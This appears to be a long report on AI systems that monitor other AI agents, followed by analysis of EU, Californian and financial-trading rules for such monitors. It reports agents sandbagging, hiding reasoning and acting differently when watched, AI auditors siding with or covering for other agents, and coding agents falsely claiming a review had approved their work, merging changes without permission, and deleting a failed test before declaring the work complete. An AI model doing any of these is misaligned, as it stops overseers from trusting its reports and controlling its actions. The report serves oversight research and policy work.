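The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. AISI would need to give the same reasoning to monitors from other companies and see whether they also got worse. But OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Exame adds that OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. The 51% figure therefore can't be treated as a general miss rate, though a change of 32 percentage points is too large to ignore.

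Researchers have also asked whether models favor models like themselves when judging them. This would matter most for a grader, which could pass that preference on to the next model. Hall and Thompson list whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company as one of the field's two big questions, but they have only begun to work on it. MALT offers limited evidence. When METR told its monitors which model had produced a transcript, they did no better or worse at spotting sandbagging. The name alone seems to have had little effect, although a model might still respond to a familiar style.

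METR's Claude monitors did rather poorly, and METR suspects that its prompt suited Claude badly. Favouritism towards Claude's own output could also have played a part, since Claude had produced all the sandbagging transcripts. Sandbagging transcripts from several companies' models would help to show whether it did.

A model might deliberately protect another model by leaving that model's misconduct out of a report. METR acknowledges that its Hugging Face investigation was not robust to deception by its AI analysts. Its conclusions therefore rest partly on the assumption that the analysts didn't lie, though the acknowledgment isn't evidence that any of them did.

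### When the supervised system is more capable

A monitor may also fail because the agent it watches is more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent and gives both players Elo ratings, as in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is *D* points behind wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

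In Engels's model, an AI system's skill at a particular oversight game rises linearly with its general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range the system cannot play the game at all, and above it the system already plays as well as the game allows. A gap in general ability can therefore matter much more in one kind of oversight than in another.

Engels applied the model to four games and estimated the chance of successful oversight when the supervised system is 400 points ahead in general ability. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% for a wargame. These chances fall further as the supervised system gets stronger.

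These estimates are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single check succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Two steps are best in this example, and Engels derives the best number of steps for more general cases.

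The low percentages are a reason to worry about opponents that are trying to win. Much of what monitors have to catch today is carelessness rather than hostility, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and an agent that isn't hiding anything is easier to supervise. A real monitor may also have advantages that a player in a game lacks, such as the power to block an action or ask a person.

More computing can partly make up for a monitor being weaker than the agent it watches. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor got better at catching a strong agent's misbehaviour when it had more time to think. The benefit was greater when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them helped further. Developers can also change the agent. A smaller model that reasons at length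 can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, although it costs more to run.

### Losing the evidence

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. This reasoning is valuable to a monitor because an agent that plans to cheat may write down the plan, and the monitor can then catch it even if the action itself looks innocent. Researchers call a system *monitorable* to the extent that others can tell from its reasoning, actions and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

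*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In MALT, hiding the reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected reward hacking, because the cheating is visible in the code, but it clearly made them worse at detecting sandbagging. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra had the opposite result. Access to the reasoning seems to help when it reveals something the actions don't, and to hurt when it contains a convincing excuse.

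A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In an April 2025 experiment described by Exame, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed Anthropic's test counted as faithful on other measures. Written reasoning is probably more informative than the 25% figure suggests, but it is still incomplete.

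Researchers have worried for some time that a model's chain of thought could become even less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect and fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for AISI, describes how this evidence might disappear. It draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

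AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of that report, lists four places where a supervisor can look: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the world and its messages to other agents. Existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but they depend on features that developers could lose. The most drastic change would be *latent reasoning*, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state and writes nothing a person could read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether watching and restricting what agents do would be enough if their reasoning became unreadable.

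By December, AISI had measured how monitorability was changing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One such property is a model's need to write out its reasoning, which gives a monitor something to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

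Models are also gaining control over what they write. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI study in which 13 older models were told to change their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they still struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Researchers in both studies told the models what to do, so the results measure ability rather than how often a model hides something on its own initiative.

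Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. In AISI's simulations, recent models completed forbidden actions without triggering an alarm more often than earlier models did. But the monitors caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

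Developers report some of the same changes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. If a company changes the agent but keeps the same monitor and prompt, the monitor's miss rate could therefore rise, and test results from the old agent may no longer apply.

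### From the laboratory to real use

Nearly all the miss rates above come from tests, which can understate or overstate how often monitors fail in real use. METR thinks MALT may make monitors look better than they are, because a model that follows an instruction to sandbag often does so obviously. Engels's games may overstate failure rates in everyday work, because they always pit the overseer against a determined opponent.

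Models also often suspect that they are being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for written signs of this suspicion in six models. Depending on the model, these signs appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of Codex. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored. A monitor that does well on test transcripts may therefore have to review rather different ones in real use.

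The failures seen in real use are fewer and less tidy. Anthropic's approver let some dangerous actions through, and METR's AI analysts took the agents' side in an investigation. Diario TI reported that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors before the attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory miss rate would not reflect such a failure, because it measures only how a monitor performs on what it is shown.

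Supervision also failed in Zhang's coding sessions in ways that may not have involved any mistake by the reviewing system. In some of the severe cases, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or added changes to the main version of a program without permission. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. The person was relying on a review that had never taken place, or on a report that left out a failure.

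Companies could try to measure real miss rates by having people check a random sample of the actions that a monitor let through. But in the example with a million actions, the 20 misses are among about 950,000 actions that raised no alarm. Reviewers would have to read about 47,000 of these on average to find one miss, so companies discover most real misses only when something else goes wrong.

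## When does European law treat a supervising AI as a safety component?

The European Union has no law specifically about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The closest is a rule about *safety components* in the AI Act, a 2024 law that places heavier duties on riskier AI systems. A monitor that counts as a safety component may also count as "high-risk". If it does, its maker must test it, state how accurate it is and make sure people can oversee it. A monitor that stops a dangerous machine may well fall under this rule, but the approvers in Claude Code and Codex almost certainly don't in their ordinary use.

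### Two tests for a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety, or property. A smoke alarm meets the first condition because its purpose is to prevent harm. Software that steers a car meets the second, even if its maker only wanted to make driving more pleasant.

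The definition changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. Lawyers usually call this regulation the Digital Omnibus on AI. It kept both tests but tied the first more firmly to intention. A component now passes the first test if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, lets the *provider* determine that purpose. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Lawmakers wanted the change because the old wording left providers unsure and could have made too many systems high-risk.

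The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which affect what counts as a safety component. One excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation and quality control. The other cancels that exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. It does not mention property, although the definition of a safety component does, so it is unclear whether a convenience feature that could damage goods but not hurt anyone would count.

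A model that checks the doses recommended by a medical device would count as a safety component even if the company called it quality control, because a missed error could injure a patient. That description would be fair for a model that only checked whether a chatbot was polite.

### Supervision as a safety function

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these tests. Their examples of safety functions include supervising or controlling another system that performs a safety function. One example is an AI system that uses sensors to supervise a safety component in real time.

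These two examples apply only if the supervised system itself protects people or property. They would cover a monitor that watches a robot's collision-avoidance system, but usually not one that watches a coding agent, because the agent's job is to write software. A supervising system can also perform a safety function directly, whatever the supervised system is for. According to the Commission, safety functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, preventing a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally, and triggering a safe stop.

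A supervising system needs very little authority to qualify as a safety component. According to the Commission, an AI system performs a safety function if it detects that a safety-related part is wearing out and needs maintenance, even if it cannot stop the machine. A system that only reviews another AI's actions afterwards and writes reports could therefore be a safety component.

### What counts as a malfunction

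The second test matters when a provider has some other purpose in mind, or claims to. The European Commission gives a broad account of malfunction that covers most of the ways in which monitors go wrong:

- *Incorrect outputs*, including false negatives and false positives. A monitor might fail to notice a person in a robot's path, or stop a car on a motorway for no reason.
- *Loss of function or availability*. A model that refuses to give a verdict, as two of the auditors in Hall and Thompson's study did, would be an example.
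- *Instability or drift*. A monitor might become less reliable after the company replaces the system it watches.
- *Errors of timing*. A correct order to stop is no use if it takes three seconds and the robot reaches the person in two.

An incorrect output counts as a failure even if the software works exactly as designed. This matters for machine-learning monitors, since practically all of them miss something. However, the Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and the failure must endanger someone or something in the context of the product.

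A monitor can create that danger by doing nothing, because the draft counts failures that leave a product in an unsafe state or prevent a protective response. A provider therefore cannot rely on the argument that the danger came from the robot rather than the monitor. The draft does not count damage to reputation, purely financial loss, minor loss of service or inconvenience.

The Commission illustrates the second test with an AI system that adjusts the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety purpose, but the system is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only schedules the heating around the family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would result in a cold house or a higher bill.

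The same reasoning applies to an orchestrator, such as an AI system that plans routes for 50 warehouse robots so that parcels move faster. If the robots rely on its routes to keep away from people, a bad route could injure someone, and the planner is a safety component. If each robot also has its own reliable collision stop, a bad route may cause only a traffic jam. The collision stops would then be safety components, but the planner might not be. A manufacturer can therefore change a supervising system's legal status by changing the equipment around it. This gives manufacturers a reason to add other safeguards, which seems sensible provided those safeguards really are independent.

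### When a safety component is high-risk

The Act's high-risk duties apply to a safety component only if it meets further conditions. Under Article 6(1), the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks whether the product meets the legal requirements. The third paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 6 excludes products that need this assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as harmless radio interference. Annex I covers products such as machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft, but not software in general.

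A manufacturer can sometimes avoid the independent check by following *harmonised standards*, technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet its rules. In the European Commission's view, the AI system is still high-risk if the product law treats an independent check as the normal route and allows self-assessment only to manufacturers who apply the standards. The draft also covers AI systems supplied separately from the product, as a software update or a remote service, so a monitor that runs in the cloud can qualify too.

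These conditions limit the effect of the words "of an AI system" in the definition. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm arguably passes the first test, because it is part of an AI system and its purpose is to protect people's health. But Article 6(1) refers only to safety components of *products*, and Annex I does not cover a general chatbot. The filter can therefore meet the definition of a safety component without carrying any high-risk duties.

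Article 6(2) also makes AI systems high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. This route requires neither an Annex I product nor a third-party assessment. The most relevant Annex III entry, on critical infrastructure, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

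Suppose an AI system at a waterworks sets the dose of a treatment chemical, and a second AI system checks each dose and can block the pump. The second system would very probably be high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft guidelines as covering systems that control or supervise another system with a safety function, but not systems that only inform, organise or optimise without directly protecting anyone.

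Components used solely for cybersecurity are also outside the critical infrastructure entry. A model that only looks for intruders on the waterworks' network would therefore not be high-risk under that entry, even though an intruder might poison the water. The European Commission notes that this exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity component in an Annex I product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

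Many monitors for AI agents fall between these categories. If the dosing system started to change its own permissions, a monitor that caught it would be doing a security team's usual work and also protecting the people who drink the water. Because of the word "solely", the rule probably still covers such a monitor if its provider also intends it to prevent physical harm. A provider that described the same monitor only as a security product would have a better chance of avoiding the duties.

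The Omnibus also imposes requirements on some output filters regardless of these conditions. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on selling also covers systems made for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, possible safeguards include classifiers, filters and abuse detection, and adequate ones should demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider of an image generator may therefore need good evidence about its filter's miss rate, whether or not the filter is a safety component.

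### A monitor that stops a warehouse robot

In a warehouse, one AI system might drive a robot between the shelves while a second watches through cameras and stops the robot when a person gets too close. The second system closely matches the European Commission's own example of a safety component, a computer vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Machinery is also in Annex I. The difficult part is the third-party assessment, which depends on the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation.

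Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (a different list from Annex I of the AI Act) has two parts. Products in Part A always need an independent check. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Part B includes devices that detect the presence of people. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

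A monitor that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly belongs in Part A. A model that its maker trains once and then freezes is harder to place, because its behaviour no longer evolves. If its maker sells it separately as a device for detecting people, Part B should cover it, and the Commission's draft treats that as enough for high-risk status. If the robot's manufacturer instead builds a frozen model into the robot and never sells it separately, neither part may apply, and the monitor could be a safety component without being a high-risk AI system. It would be odd for the same monitor, with the same miss rate, to have a different status because of how it was sold.

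If the monitor is high-risk, most of the requirements for it will come from machinery law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which lists products governed by their own sector's rules instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

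That list leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work. The AI Act would therefore not require the warehouse operator to assign trained people to oversee the monitor, although workplace safety law would still apply.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and includes some rules for machine learning. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a dangerous way while the machine is learning. Software that ensures a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year.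 EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards for AI under the Regulation are not yet available, but the essential safety requirements apply anyway.

The Regulation has separate rules for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, which would include many warehouse robots. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and warns of present or approaching danger. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and into a state where it creates no further risk. These actions are available only if the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through equipment such as cameras, and the protective devices are working.

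The Regulation defines the supervisor as a person. An AI system could help that person by spotting dangers, but it could not take over the role. The Regulation also requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. OpenAI had no equivalent safeguard for the cybersecurity test in July, which ran without its monitors.

### A model that approves a bank's coding agent

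A bank might use a coding agent to maintain its payment software and a second model to allow or block the agent's commands. If the second model wrongly approved a command, the agent could delete account records or publish customers' data. The harm could be very large, but it would mainly concern money and data.

The approver would have trouble meeting either test in Article 3(14). Its purpose is to protect the bank's systems rather than people's health and safety, and the European Commission does not treat purely financial loss as endangerment. The draft does count loss of or damage to property, so a lawyer might argue that deleted records are damaged property. The draft does not mention data, but the argument probably would not matter, because Annex I does not cover coding agents and no product law requires a third party to assess them.

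Annex III doesn't cover the approver either. The entry on credit scoring applies to AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the approver assesses commands. The entry on critical digital infrastructure refers to services and facilities such as data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points, and EU law lists banking as a separate sector.

The result could change if the bank used a model to check each decision of an AI credit scorer before the customer received it. The checking model could then be part of a high-risk AI system, and the provider would have to include it when testing that system. The EU's rules on IT resilience in finance also apply to the bank, however its approver is classified.

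The table gives the likely result for the main examples. Courts have not ruled on any of them.

| Supervising system | Safety component? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a warehouse robot near people | Yes | Yes, if machinery law calls for a third-party assessment |
| Checks chemical doses at a waterworks | Yes | Yes, as critical infrastructure |
| Only looks for intruders at a waterworks | No, under the critical infrastructure entry | No |
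| Approves a bank's coding agent | Probably not | No |
| Stops a chatbot encouraging self-harm | Arguably | No |

A monitor that prevents bruised ankles can therefore face stricter duties than one that protects the records of a million bank customers. Because the Act focuses on physical safety, its test gives little weight to how much authority a monitor has or how much people rely on it. The bank's monitor may have full power to let a command run, and the bank's engineers may have stopped reading the commands themselves, but neither fact makes the monitor high-risk.

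### What high-risk status would demand

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the duties for high-risk AI systems in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act. The dose checker at the waterworks is an example of how these duties would apply to a supervising system.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance. For the dose checker, one obvious threshold is a maximum miss rate. The Act does not specify this rate, whereas industrial safety standards use integrity levels, which are graded targets for how reliably a safety function must work.

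A demanding threshold requires a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the checker misses no more than 1% of dangerous doses, the provider would have to test it on about 300 such doses and find that it catches every one. Anthropic's most realistic test of its approver included only 52 dangerous actions.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. A single accuracy figure would be of little use here, because if one dose in 10,000 is dangerous, a checker that approves every dose is 99.99% accurate. The waterworks needs the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so the provider should decide what the pump does if the checker returns no result.

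Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A useful log would include the doses the checker approved as well as those it blocked, because any dose it wrongly allowed would be among the approvals. The waterworks, as deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

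Article 14, on human oversight, is the hardest to apply. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. A person must therefore oversee the supervising AI as it oversees another AI system.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 fits AI agents badly. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this, at least if oversight means a person judging each action. Overriding an output is also of little use if the output gave an agent permission to delete a database and the agent has already deleted it.

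However, Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, not a person's approval of every action. The waterworks could have an engineer review a sample of approved doses each day, investigate sudden changes in the number of blocked doses, and switch to manual dosing when something looks wrong. This would give the engineer real control over the checker as a whole, but the checker could still approve a fatal dose between reviews, so the provider would need another safeguard, such as a mechanical limit on the pump. The Act also requires oversight by natural persons, so adding a third AI system to watch the second would not be enough.

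### Who carries the duties

Most supervising systems like those OpenAI and Anthropic use are general-purpose language models with special instructions. The companies that make these models may never have intended them to check chemical doses. Responsibility then depends on who gave the model that purpose.

If an engineering firm builds the dose checker on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider and the waterworks is the deployer. If the waterworks builds the checker for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. The model's developer remains responsible for the model, but is not automatically the provider of every system others build with it.

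The original company can still become the provider of a high-risk system through how it presents a product. According to the European Commission, the intended purpose depends on the instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and other statements taken together. If a company offers an AI system for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help much if the company's advertisements show its assistant monitoring pumps.

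If the exclusion is clear and consistent, responsibility can move to the customer. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A waterworks that took a ready-made office assistant and set it to check doses would have to meet all the requirements itself. A company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one also takes on a provider's duties.

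The new provider will usually know much less about the system than the original one. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This could help a great deal with a monitor, since its original provider may know that it tends to accept an agent's excuses or refuses certain tasks. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A waterworks that ignored such a restriction would still take on all the duties of a provider, without any right to this help.

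Article 25(4) also requires a company that supplies a model or tool for use in a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Breaches of these cooperation duties can now lead to fines.

None of this applies directly to the warehouse robot, because machinery is now in Section B, which Article 25 does not cover. The Omnibus also does not include Article 25 among the provisions that the new machinery rules must reflect. The manufacturer would have to get the information it needs about a general-purpose model through its contract with the supplier.

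National authorities would oversee most of these cases. The amended Article 75, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It excludes systems that are related to Annex I products or fall under the critical infrastructure entry of Annex III, the main categories in which safety components become high-risk. The officials who check a supervising AI may therefore know more about lifts or water supplies than about language models.

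### Draft guidelines and later dates

The European Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, before the EU adopted the Omnibus. They quote the old definition of a safety component. This has limited effect, because the Commission's explanation of a safety function is almost the same as the clause that the Omnibus later added.

According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft guidelines to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless considers the draft a strong indication of how national authorities will approach the law. The inclusion of supervision and control among the safety functions therefore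 deserves to be taken seriously, but it appears only in the guidelines, and a court could disagree with it.

The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

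Some monitors will be exempt from these duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and the Omnibus explains that this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For a private waterworks, replacing the language model inside its dose checker might well count as a significant change. If it did, the company would have a reason to keep an old checker while the AI system it supervises becomes more capable.

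## What do rules for frontier developers and automated trading ask of supervising systems?

The EU's rules on safety components do not cover most monitors of coding agents, but other laws can still apply to them. Recent laws on frontier AI require large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model evades oversight, which covers much of their internal monitoring. Financial law provides a stricter precedent. For more than a decade, American brokers have had to run automatic checks on computer-generated orders, under rules that set who may adjust the checks and how often someone must review them.

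### Frontier developers write their own plans

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the framework must cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

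OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is the kind of safeguard that such a framework should describe. But SB 53 sets no standard for the monitor itself, such as a maximum miss rate, a deadline for a person to read an alert, or a test the monitor must pass before the developer relies on it.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having a language model review every internal session and a person read critical alerts within an hour. If nobody reads a critical alert until the next morning, the developer has broken its framework and therefore the law, but it has probably complied if the monitor runs as described and misses half of the bad sessions.

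This gives developers a reason to promise little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with monitoring in general. A company that monitors very little can plausibly claim that it did not know about a failure, whereas thorough monitoring produces evidence that it knew and should have acted.

An outside audit could measure how well a monitor works, whatever the developer has promised. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits and, for certain AI systems, a "kill switch", but the final law requires neither.

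SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because the definition covers the supervised model's behaviour, developers do not have to report a monitor that merely overlooks misconduct, even if this happens often.

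The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an approver let an agent delete one customer's database, the harm would fall far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers to describe their own safeguards and then follow them, though it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

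The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to setting a standard for the monitor. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, that hold up when people try to defeat them. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, the company must test whether the safeguard works as planned and whether anyone could get around it.

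A signatory that relies on an output filter therefore needs evidence about that filter. The signatory still chooses most details of the test, and the Code does not specify an acceptable miss rate.

### Automatic checks on automatic traders

Trading firms use software that can send thousands of orders before a person notices a mistake. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later brought its first case under the Market Access Rule against Knight.

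The SEC had adopted that rule in 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies it to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give their customers such access. The broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, that exceed sensible limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. If the limit is 10,000 shares and a program tries to buy 100,000, the check rejects the order, whatever the reason for it.

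A broker's controls have to reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rule out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately tries to cancel it. Someone might accept the order before the cancellation arrives. A monitor that reviews an AI agent's command a few seconds after it runs has the same weakness.

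The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC's staff, only the broker may adjust them during the day, and it cannot hand this power even to another broker in the same corporate group. The only exception is that a broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker run specific regulatory checks, if that customer knows more about the person behind the trade. The first broker remains responsible for whether those checks work, and it can never hand over the financial limits.

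Brokers may buy their checks from another company, provided that company is independent of the customer whose orders it will check. The SEC judges independence by the real relationship between the two, so a supplier with separate owners would still fail if it had a business relationship with the customer that could interfere with its work. The broker must also investigate the supplier's tools itself rather than simply accept the supplier's assurances.

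FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that relied on suppliers' checks without understanding them. Some let a trading venue set their financial limits. A company that buys an AI monitor could easily make the same mistake, since it may know even less about how a language model reaches its decisions than those firms knew about their suppliers' checks.

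### The EU's time limits and tests

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets more detailed rules for investment firms that use trading algorithms. Like the American rule, it requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders. It also limits how many messages a firm can send and how many times a strategy can run. Once a strategy reaches its limit, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on.

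The main time limits and test duties in the two sets of rules are as follows.

| Duty | Where | Time limit or test |
|---|---|---|
| Kill function | EU | The firm must be able to "cancel immediately" any or all unexecuted orders |
| Real-time alerts | EU | "within five seconds after the relevant event" |
| Alerts about possible market manipulation | EU | At the beginning of the next trading day, or at its end if the process is partly manual |
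| Review of the manipulation monitor | EU | "at least once a year" |
| Stress test | EU | Every year, at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months |
| Validation of algorithms and governance | EU | Every year, with a written report |
| Review of controls | US | "no less frequently than annually", plus a yearly certificate from the chief executive |

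The stress test covers the safeguards as well as the trading algorithms. If a firm's peak over the previous six months was 3 million messages, it must show that its order limits, alerts and kill function still work at 6 million. SB 53 requires no comparable test of a frontier developer's monitors.

The EU rules also require monitoring by people who do not profit from the algorithm. The trader in charge monitors it in real time, and so does a risk control function whose staff are independent of the trader and have the authority to challenge the trader. The firm's risk management function writes the yearly validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management must approve it.

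Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach a trading firm's monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its procedures for contacting people out of hours. By contrast, OpenAI's alerts about evaluations can page someone only during working hours.

Firms may not follow rules even when they are detailed. The UK kept the EU regulation after Brexit, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how a sample of trading firms applied it. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the review, most firms understood their obligations, but their compliance varied significantly even after allowing for differences in size and complexity.

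Regulators are also still working out how these rules apply to AI. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing in February that touches on AI in algorithmic trading. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the 2017 regulation does not mention AI explicitly, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their yearly self-assessments.

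### Fixed limits and open-ended judgements

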